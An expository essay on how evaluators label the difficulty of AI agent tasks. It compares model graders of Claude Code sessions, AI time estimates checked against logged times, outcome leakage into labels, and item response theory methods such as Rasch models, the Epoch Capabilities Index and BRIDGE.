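Rating a task takes less work than timing it, but someone still has to read the task. That is manageable for a benchmark of 500 problems but impractical for the work people give agents every day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the 27 minutes per rating that OpenAI's developers needed, rating each session once would take about 90 people a year (180,000 hours), whereas a model grader can read them all.

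Real sessions are worth grading because they show things that benchmarks miss. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that transcripts are a by-product of people's ordinary work and reflect how messy it is, whereas benchmarks take a lot of effort to build and models soon master them. But people mostly give AI tasks they expect it to complete, so a high success rate reveals little about the tasks they keep for themselves.

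A model can also apply one written rubric to every session. Ninety human raters would need training to agree on what counts as a substantial task, and the seven trained raters in Oliva and colleagues' study did not agree reliably even on whether tasks were fair. If the evaluators later improve the rubric, a model can relabel every session they have kept, while few evaluators could afford to rehire human raters to do the same.

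Using a model also helps protect privacy. Coding sessions can contain unreleased software or customers' data, and most users wouldn't want a stranger to read them. In Anthropic's analysis system, Claude reads the transcripts and researchers see only aggregate results. The researchers therefore can't open a session to see whether its label makes sense, so they have to check the labels indirectly. For the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared the labels with automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. This is good evidence that a model can tell what kind of work a session contained, but such logs can't confirm that the work was hard. Anthropic adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer. That is a reason to use a model, but it also makes the model's accuracy hard to measure.

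### Anthropic's success-by-tier chart

A model grader makes possible charts like the one in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Anthropic plots the success rate of its staff's Claude Code sessions on trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks, for models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

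Anthropic calls a task open-ended when nobody has spelled out what the work requires and even the engineer may not know what a solution would look like. In one example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken two to three days.

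Anthropic says a Claude judge decided whether each session succeeded, counting it as successful only if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. Anthropic doesn't say who or what sorted the sessions into tiers, whether the sorting relied on the request alone or on the whole session, or whether the same grader with the same instructions handled all six months. A Claude model probably assigned the tiers, since Anthropic's other studies of this kind work that way.

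The tier names are also a problem, because trivial, routine and substantial suggest increasing amounts of work, while open-ended describes how clear the request is. Without the rubric, an outsider can't tell which tier fits a vague request that takes ten minutes or a precise one that takes a week.

The rise from 26% to 76% is very fast, increasing the odds of success about ninefold, from 0.35 to 3.2. If METR's curve applied to this tier with a slope β of 1, and the tasks stayed equally hard, the time horizon would also have grown ninefold. METR's own horizons, doubling roughly every four months, would have grown by a factor of about 2.8 over the same period. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's tiers aren't bands of human time. Claude may well have improved faster on Anthropic's internal work than on METR's suite, particularly as its users learned to work with it. But a gap this large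 is a reason to ask how the labels were made.

The success rate also depends on how strictly success is defined. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, 77% of sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task were at least partly successful. Only 15% were "verified" successes, which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Among more expert users, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful and 28–33% were verified successes.

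A Claude judge might also favour Claude. Anthropic tested for this in a separate experiment on whether models could suggest a better next step than a human researcher had taken. In 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That judge evidently didn't favour Claude automatically, though Anthropic describes no similar check for the success-by-tier chart.

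### Complexity scores

Anthropic had already graded difficulty in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), a study of its own staff. It scored the complexity of each task in 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (work that would take human experts weeks or months). The average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August. Tasks averaging 3.2 included troubleshooting import errors in Python, and tasks averaging 3.8 included building and optimising caching systems, which store results so a program needn't recompute them.

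The caching work is clearly harder, so the scores seem to put these examples in the right order. But 3.2 seems high for import errors, since most take minutes or hours to fix and the scale extends to months of expert work. It's also unclear how much harder the average task became, because the step from 4 to 5 may represent far more work than the step from 1 to 2.

Over the same six months, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in each session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic concludes that its staff were delegating harder work with less oversight. This is plausible, but all three measures come from the same transcripts, and a grader may rate a task as more complex because the transcript shows a long chain of actions. If so, a new model that does more per instruction would raise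 the complexity score even if people gave it the same tasks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on internal users' "most challenging tasks" doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude generated the study's classifications. Anthropic validated them against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. If Claude treated corrections as a sign of failure when judging success, as the judge in *When AI builds itself* does, the two trends would be partly the same finding.

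### Testing Claude's time estimates

An estimate in hours is easier to check than a complexity score, because somebody may have recorded how long the work took. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat app and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed for the tasks in them. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes.

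Rewording the question made little difference to Claude's estimates. Across 1,800 conversations, the logarithms of the estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. Claude therefore grades consistently, though its estimates could still be wrong.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 tasks that open-source projects had logged in JIRA, a program for tracking software work. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and later recorded the actual time. Claude made its estimates from only the title and description. The table compares both sets of estimates with the recorded times. The rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tasks, and r_log is the ordinary correlation between the logarithms of estimated and recorded times.

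| Who estimated | Rank correlation | r_log |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers did, even though the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. It did much worse on r_log. Its estimates accounted for 21% of the variation in logged task length, compared with 45% for the developers' estimates (these figures are the squared correlations). Like the expert judges in educational testing, Claude is better at ranking tasks than at estimating the absolute level of each one.

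Its estimates were also compressed, meaning too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Some compression is sensible, because a forecaster with little information makes smaller errors by guessing near the middle. But it makes tasks look closer in length on a chart than they are. If a one-hour task is labelled as two hours and a 16-hour task as eight, tasks that differ by a factor of 16 appear to differ by a factor of four.

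Occasionally the error is enormous. Anthropic mentions that Claude estimated some programming tasks would take people years. The productivity study reduces the effect of such errors by taking the median estimate for each type of task, but a chart that labels every session separately doesn't have that safeguard.

METR got closer agreement with a more elaborate method. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but left the code changes intact, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do the same work. GPT-5's estimates had an r_log of 0.83 with 34 human estimates and were typically within a factor of two to three of them, though most were longer.

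METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 that Anthropic found for developers. But Anthropic compared the developers' estimates with recorded times, while METR compared its judge's estimates with other estimates, most of them from the people who had run the sessions. If people and models misjudge tasks in the same way, they can agree closely and both be wrong. A correlation also tends to be higher when the tasks vary more in length, so figures from different collections of tasks are hard to compare. The same caution applies to *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), in which Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports an r_log of 0.74 for its own specially tuned estimator.

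### A horizon made from estimates

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, combines success rates with estimates of how long tasks would take a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, for the January 2026 edition, Claude estimated both from a million chat app conversations and a million transcripts from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

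On the API, Claude's success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to 45% for tasks over five hours, passing 50% at about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that the rate in the chat app wouldn't fall to 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours. It attributes the difference to chat users being able to correct Claude along the way.

These look like time horizons, but success falls much more slowly with task length than it does in METR's data. If the typical API task under an hour takes half an hour, the figures imply a slope β of about 0.2, compared with 0.8 to 1 for METR's suite. Random errors in the time estimates could explain part of this difference, since they cause some short tasks to be counted as long and some long tasks as short. Users' choices could explain more, because people who expect Claude to fail at a long task may not ask it to try.

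A flat curve makes the horizon extremely sensitive to the judge. If a slightly more generous judge raised the success rate at the old horizon from 50% to 55%, the horizon would grow by about a quarter with a β of 0.9, but by a factor of 2.7 with a β of 0.2. The difference between 3.5 and 19 hours is therefore less dramatic than it sounds.

In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the average human time for tasks in the chat app fell by about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026. Personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of the total, and Anthropic attributes a broader decline in complexity to such casual use. The drop in average time slightly supports model grading, since it shows that Claude's estimates don't rise with every report.

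### Rating separate demands

A grader that gives a single score must decide how to weigh specialist knowledge against hours of tedious work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating each question on 18 scales. Some cover kinds of reasoning or knowledge, and others cover features such as how unusual the question is and how hard the answer is to guess. A written rubric describes the levels of each scale, starting at 0 for no demand.

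GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and a sample of its ratings agreed closely with human ratings. This shows that the model applied the rubrics much as people did, but not that the rubrics capture what makes a question hard. The ratings also helped to predict which questions an AI model would answer correctly, which is better evidence that the rubrics capture difficulty.

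The approach suits difficulty labels because the grader rates the question rather than anyone's attempt at it. A published rubric also lets other researchers repeat the ratings with a different model. But most of these questions need only one answer, whereas the demands of an agent task depend partly on the files, tools and error messages the agent encounters. Evaluators would need to write and test new scales for these demands, and they would still need timings to convert ratings into hours.

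### When the grader sees how the session went

A request to fix a failing test could involve a typo or a week of investigation. The best reason to let a grader read the whole session is that the transcript usually shows which. But the transcript also shows how well the agent did. A task looks easy if the agent finds the fault immediately, and hard if it tries six things and gives up. The label then partly depends on the outcome, so a chart of success by difficulty partly compares the outcome with itself.

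The size of the error depends on how differently the grader treats successes and failures. Suppose some tasks that belong in the hard tier get an easier label, and no others move in. Then:

odds of success among tasks labelled hard = k × odds of success among all hard tasks

k = P(labelled hard, given success) / P(labelled hard, given failure)

If the agent solves 60 of 100 hard tasks, the true odds of success are 1.5. A grader that labels a third of the successes as easier because they went smoothly has a k of 2/3, which reduces the odds to 1 and the success rate to 50%. A grader that labels half of the failures as easier because they produced little has a k of 2, which raises the odds to 3 and the success rate to 75%. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, k is 1 and the success rate stays at 60%.

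METR's transcript study contains an extreme case of failures losing their difficulty labels, because its instructions tell the judge to give failed or rejected work zero minutes. This makes sense for METR, which wanted to know how much useful work its staff got from Claude Code. But if someone reused the estimates as difficulty labels, every task the judge considered a failure would be labelled zero minutes, and the agent would appear to have succeeded at every longer task. That mistake would be easy to make, since the judge submits its estimate through a tool called "tag_difficulty".

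Leakage is often harder to spot. In its autonomy study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This may show that Claude recognises when it is unsure. But if the grader saw those questions when it rated the tasks, it could have taken them as a sign of complexity, and some of the pattern would then come from the grading.

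If the tiers in Anthropic's success-by-tier chart were based on whole sessions, it's hard to guess which way the error would go. The 76% success rate would be too low if the grader rated problems as easier because the sessions went smoothly, and too high if it treated impressive results as proof of difficult problems. If the error multiplied the odds of success by a constant k, the ninefold growth in those odds would be unchanged. But k could change as sessions become smoother, or when the evaluators switch to a newer grader.

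### Labelling from the request alone

The remedy is to hide the outcome from the grader. The grader should see the user's request and, ideally, the code as it stood before the agent started, but not which AI model did the work. A separate judge can then read the transcript and decide whether the session succeeded, without seeing the difficulty label.

Anthropic used a similar separation in its experiment on next steps. It gave the models making suggestions only the part of the session before the researcher's detour, but told the judge how the session had turned out. Cutting the transcript just after the opening request would likewise hide the outcome from a model grading difficulty.

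Opening requests can be uninformative, however. A typical Claude Code session has about four exchanges, and the user may not explain the problem properly until the third, or may have moved on to a different problem by then. Showing the grader the later messages would help, but they can also reveal how well the agent is doing, as when the user complains that the program still crashes. One solution is to have another model combine the user's messages into a single task description without the feedback, and have the evaluators check a sample of these descriptions for any feedback left in.

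Labels based on requests will also be less precise. The JIRA test gives some idea of how much less, because Claude saw only a title and description and reached an r_log of 0.46. (Claude read whole conversations for the estimates in Anthropic's productivity study, so the test is weak evidence about those.) Imprecise labels put some medium tasks in the hard tier and some hard tasks in the medium tier, which brings the tiers' success rates closer together. That makes the chart less informative, but the agent's performance still doesn't affect which tasks count as hard.

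People can also check these labels more easily. A whole session may be too long for a human rater, but a request usually isn't. Experts could rate a few hundred requests from users who agree to share them. Evaluators could also have the model label a few thousand sessions twice, once from the request and once from the whole transcript. Similar success rates in each tier would suggest little leakage, and a large difference would suggest more, although the lower precision of the request-only labels could account for some of it.

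## The case for computing difficulty from results

A grader that sees how a session ended may let the outcome influence the label. Computing difficulty from results uses outcomes deliberately, but it combines those of many agents, so nobody has to judge how hard a task is. A task is hard if only the strongest agents solve it and easy if nearly all of them do.

The method needs a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task, with a 1 in each cell where the agent solved the task and a 0 where it didn't. Benchmark runs already produce such tables, so computing the labels takes almost no extra work. The labels also don't depend on how fast a contractor worked, whether an expert had seen the solution, or how somebody worded a rubric.

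The simplest difficulty label computed from results is the share of agents that fail the task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that the label should also depend on how capable those agents are. If five of ten weak agents fail one task and five of ten strong agents fail another, the failure rates are the same, but the second task is probably much harder. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

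### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, does this by giving each agent an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. The probability that the agent solves the task is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P depends only on the difference between the agent's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. P is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, 0.50 when the two are equal, and 0.27 when ability is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every task.

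METR's curve has the same shape as the Rasch model's, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from how long it takes humans. With the Rasch model, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. Testing professionals call this calibration when it is used to put the difficulties on a common scale.

A comparison of two tasks, i and j, shows how it works. Suppose many agents attempt both. Under the Rasch model, agents that solve both or fail both provide no information about which task is harder, so they can be ignored. Of the remaining 80 agents, 60 solved only i and 20 solved only j. For any one agent, the chance of solving only i is Pᵢ(1 − Pⱼ), and the chance of solving only j is Pⱼ(1 − Pᵢ). Dividing the first by the second gives:

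P(only i) / P(only j) = exp(θ − bᵢ) / exp(θ − bⱼ) = exp(bⱼ − bᵢ)

The agent's ability cancels out. The observed ratio is 60 to 20, or 3, so task j is harder than task i by ln 3, about 1.1 units.

The answer would be the same with stronger or weaker agents. Agents two units above task i would solve it 88% of the time and task j 71% of the time. About 25.5% of them would solve only i, and 8.5% only j. Agents two units below task i would solve it 12% of the time and task j 4% of the time. About 11.4% of them would solve only i, and 3.8% only j. In both groups, three times as many agents would solve only i as only j, although the gap in success rates between the tasks is 17 percentage points for the stronger agents and 8 for the weaker ones.

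This property is called specific objectivity. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) defines it as the requirement that a comparison between two items should not depend on which students answered them, and that a comparison between two students should not depend on which items they answered. This is useful for a chart that covers several years, because the agents of 2026 are much stronger than those of 2024. If the Rasch model holds, results from either group should show the same difference in difficulty between two unchanged tasks, apart from random error.

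The comparisons also form chains. If j is 1.1 units harder than i, and k is 0.7 units harder than j, then k is 1.8 units harder than i, even if no agent attempted both i and k. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) develops a way to estimate all the difficulties from such pairs. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) proves limits on a related method's error that hold for sparser tables of results than an earlier method required.

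All of this depends on the model holding, which requires, among other things, that one number captures an agent's ability. Suppose task i involves web browsing and task j involves programming. Agents specialised in programming would make j look easier than general-purpose agents would, and θ would no longer cancel out, because each agent would have a different ability for each task.

### Tasks that separate agents sharply

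The Rasch model also assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is still the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example item with a discrimination of about 2.45. As an agent's ability rises from half a unit below that item's difficulty to half a unit above it, its chance of success rises from 23% to 77%. With a discrimination of 1, it would rise only from 38% to 62%.

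The extra parameter usually makes the model fit better, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty can then depend on the agent. For example, if one task has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and another has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, an agent with an ability of 0 solves the first 50% of the time and the second 27% of the time. An agent with an ability of 2 solves the first 88% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The second task is harder for the weaker agent and easier for the stronger one.

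When items don't fit the Rasch model, its supporters drop or rewrite them, because they want a measuring instrument and not just a good description of the data. Evaluators of AI agents could do the same, but they'd have to be careful about which tasks they dropped. If agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, the tasks that show this are likely to fit the model worst.

With enough data, the estimates can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 1,000 AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. It then split the AI models at random into two groups of 500 and estimated the questions' difficulties separately from each group's results. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992.

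That shows that chance had little effect on the difficulties, but not that weak and strong models would give the same ones, because a random split puts both kinds in each group. The 1,000 entries also contained only 50 combinations of model family and size, so variants of the same model must often have ended up on opposite sides of the split. Calibrating the questions once with the weakest 500 models and once with the strongest 500 would be a tougher test.

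### What the results leave open

Results can't determine where the scale's zero is. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, or the probabilities that depend on those differences, so researchers have to choose a zero. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) makes the difficulties add up to zero. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, set the average ability of the agents to zero.

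The choice of zero point matters when researchers add new agents. Suppose 100 agents have an average ability of zero, and 100 new ones average two units higher. If the researchers set the new overall average to zero, every old task's difficulty falls by one unit, even though neither the tasks nor the differences in difficulty between them have changed. Test makers have methods for linking scales across years to prevent this.

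The unit is also a convention. In the two-parameter model, researchers can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations without changing any prediction. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, but that unit is a change in the odds of success, not an amount of work. Researchers need human timings to convert it into hours, and the 2026 method BRIDGE uses them for this.

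Tasks that every agent fails are a problem for charts of AI progress because results alone can't give them a finite difficulty. Raising the estimated difficulty of such a task always makes the results more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. For a task that every agent solves, the best estimate is minus infinity. Researchers can get a finite number by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but then the number depends largely on that assumption. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks contain many questions that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. Evaluators most want to label the hardest agent tasks before agents can do them, but they can't compute those labels mainly from results until some agent succeeds.

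When few agents are tested, difficulty estimates are uncertain even for ordinary tasks. If 60 agents solve task i but not task j, and 20 solve j but not i, the estimated difference in difficulty is 1.1 units, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.6. If the numbers were 6 and 2, the estimate would still be 1.1, but the interval would run from −0.5 to 2.7, so it wouldn't be clear which task was harder.

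Eighty agents can also provide much less information than eighty independent ones would. If most are versions of one AI model with slightly different scaffolds, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The tasks can overlap too. Item response theory assumes that, once ability is taken into account, success on one task does not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* lists common violations, such as duplicated items and items that reward the same narrow trick. Ten bugs in the same software project could easily violate this assumption.

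### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the two-parameter model to put benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as a single item and use an AI model's score on it in place of the probability of success. They fitted the two-parameter model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

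Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model B scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope, Epoch's term for discrimination, of 1. B is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder. Model A was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, so it is one unit below B. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and also scored 50%, so it is one unit above B and two units above A.

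The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about exactly where a model stands.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Which benchmark is harder therefore depends on the model, and sorting benchmarks by difficulty alone would hide this.

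Epoch AI's *FAQ* emphasises that nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The drawback is that a model's score, unlike a METR time horizon, can shift slightly when Epoch adds data about other models.

The fitted scores are fairly close to the real ones. The model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests the fit on data left out of it. The results therefore support the index's ranking of models more strongly than the exact distances between them, which depend partly on the choice of curve.

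The hardest benchmarks have a milder form of the problem with unsolved tasks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. If so, the estimates should fall as better models arrive, even if the benchmarks stay the same.

The index's other main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software engineering benchmarks than their overall scores predict, and worse on mathematics. The same page notes that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems on average, not for people.

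The index treats each benchmark as one item, so it can't label individual tasks. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because only average scores are published for many benchmarks. The approach also means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the underlying results would be the same.

### Difficulty labels for individual agent tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, computed difficulties for individual tasks in four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, which asks agents to make software run faster. They used the Rasch model but divided each agent's ability into two parts:

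P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

This helps because different benchmarks rarely test exactly the same agents. For example, two benchmarks might run the same AI model with different scaffolds. If models and scaffolds have separate ability estimates, a shared model or a shared scaffold can connect the benchmarks, just as shared models do in Epoch's index.

The researchers also wanted labels for tasks that no agent had attempted. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate features of each task, such as how much specialist knowledge it required and how complex the solution was. Another language model converted the text of each task and its solution into a list of numbers. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the computed difficulties from the ratings and these numbers. This is a form of model grading, but the ratings affect the labels only as far as they help to predict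 agents' results.

They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The table shows the best prediction for each test. The upper bound comes from a model fitted to all the results, including those it was supposed to predict.

| What was new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Best prediction | Upper bound |
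|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

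The predictions for new agents were nearly as good as possible, although these agents were only new combinations of models and scaffolds the researchers had already seen separately. Predicting the difficulty of new tasks is much harder. The features closed about a third to a half of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound.

Krsteski and Meyer argue that AUC overstates how good such predictions are. They computed difficulties for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, using results from 497 agents. Their fitted Rasch model had an AUC of 0.937. But when they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715, because the model still included each agent's ability, and stronger agents succeed more often.

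This is a good reason not to be impressed by an AUC of 0.8 alone. It weakens Ge and colleagues' conclusions less, because their baseline for new tasks also treats all tasks as equally hard, and their predictions clearly beat it.

Krsteski and Meyer instead checked whether predictions ranked the tasks within each benchmark correctly. Their predictor used features such as small language models' uncertainty about each successive word of an analysis of the task. Its rank correlation with the computed difficulties was 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks not used in training. A version with a correlation of 0.45 correctly identified the harder of two tasks 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy may be enough to help a designer choose which draft tasks to try first, but it is far too low for labelling tasks on a chart.

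Computed difficulties also let evaluators test new agents with fewer tasks. A task is most informative when the agent's chance of success is close to 50%, so evaluators can choose each task based on the agent's results so far. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten questions chosen this way could recover the scores on several safety benchmarks, which reduced the cost by 97% to 99%.

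### Is the method circular?

Computing difficulty from results can look circular, since tasks are rated hard because agents fail them and agents are rated weak because they fail hard tasks. It may seem that a computer could fit such ratings to any table of results.

The Rasch model can't fit every possible set of results, because it has far fewer numbers to adjust than results to explain. If 100 agents attempt 500 tasks, there are 50,000 results but only 600 numbers to adjust, one ability for each agent and one difficulty for each task. The model would fit badly if strong agents often failed tasks that weak agents solved, or if different tasks were easy for different agents.

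Researchers can test computed difficulties by hiding some results, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of the results at a time on SWE-bench Verified and predicted them with an AUC of 0.939, almost as high as when the fit included every result. Treating all tasks as equally hard gives an AUC of about 0.72 on that benchmark, so the computed difficulties must contain information about the tasks.

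The test can also leave out a whole AI model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, removes each of 47 model configurations in turn, recalculates the difficulties from the other 46, and scores the missing one. A model's own failures therefore can't make the tasks it is judged on look harder. Nearly every model also produced longer reasoning on problems with a higher computed difficulty. Because the calculation uses only scores, the longer reasoning is some independent evidence that the difficulties reflect the problems themselves.

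Epoch's index also predicts an outside measure, METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the index and the horizon on about 60% of the models with METR horizons, then predicted the horizons of the others. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, even though it uses no human times. This supports the index's estimates of the models' abilities more directly than its estimates of difficulty.

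However, most of these tests use agents of roughly the same generation, so they don't show that the difficulties will still be right for an agent that works quite differently from its predecessors. Researchers could test this by calibrating tasks with agents released before a certain date and checking how well the difficulties predict the results of later agents.

Good predictions also don't show why a task is hard. If a task's tests reject correct solutions, the model will correctly predict that agents fail it, and the task will look difficult. Krsteski and Meyer describe a SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI had flagged because its description left out necessary information. Only 9% of attempts succeeded, and the task's computed difficulty was much higher than predicted from its features. Another task, which OpenAI had discussed as one models may have seen in training, was easier than predicted,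 with 72% of attempts succeeding. Two examples don't establish how reliable this comparison is, but an evaluator who finds a gap between computed and predicted difficulty should read the task before putting it in the hard tier.

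## Is a task that is hard for people also hard for AI?

Computed difficulties come from AI results alone, so evaluators can use them to check the labels that come from people. Human timings and expert estimates are useful on an AI chart only if tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for AI. If agents found four-hour tasks no harder than ten-minute ones, a rising time horizon would reveal little about what they could do, even if the timings were accurate. Computed difficulty doesn't depend on this assumption, but it lacks the hours and minutes that make METR's chart easy to read.

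### A straight line between the two

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, put both kinds of difficulty on one graph. They gathered AI results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and fitted the two-parameter model to all of them at once. For the METR tasks, they then compared each task's computed difficulty, b, with its human time, h:

log h = slope × b + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. A task one unit harder for AI takes people about 2.26 times as long, and a task three units harder takes them more than 11 times as long. Only 51% of the possible model-task pairs had a result, but the difficulties don't seem to depend much on which pairs had one. When the researchers deleted half of the results and recalculated, the tasks stayed in nearly the same order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

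Much of the good fit comes from the enormous range of task lengths in METR's data. Almost any measure of difficulty would separate a two-second question from an eight-hour research problem. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, chelsea 1, reports the share of variation in AI difficulty that human time explains (R²) within each of METR's three suites. It was 0.27 for the one-step questions, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. The RE-Bench figure means little, because all of its problems have labels of about eight hours. HCAST is a fairer test, since its tasks range from minutes to many hours. Its R² drops to 0.41 without the tasks whose times are only estimates.

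Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. Suppose AI ability, which is on the same logarithmic scale as task difficulty, rises steadily from year to year. METR's horizons grow exponentially, so their logarithm also rises steadily, and plotting the two against each other gives a straight line. But this argument relies on METR's trend, so it can't support that trend independently. It also concerns the best models over time, and individual tasks could still lie far from the line.

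### Human times that nobody measured

Liu and colleagues used the line to estimate, from AI results alone, how long a task takes people. For SWE-bench Verified, their typical estimate is higher in each successive OpenAI time band. Their estimates matched the bands better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. The two models' estimates were too close together, and Anthropic found the same compression in Claude's.

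On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the first-solve time, with an R² of 0.45. This agreement is surprisingly close. The estimates come from a line based on the times of METR's contractors, while a first-solve time is that of the fastest team in a competition, so the estimates ought to be noticeably longer. The researchers also left out every task that no model had solved, so the comparison doesn't cover the hardest problems.

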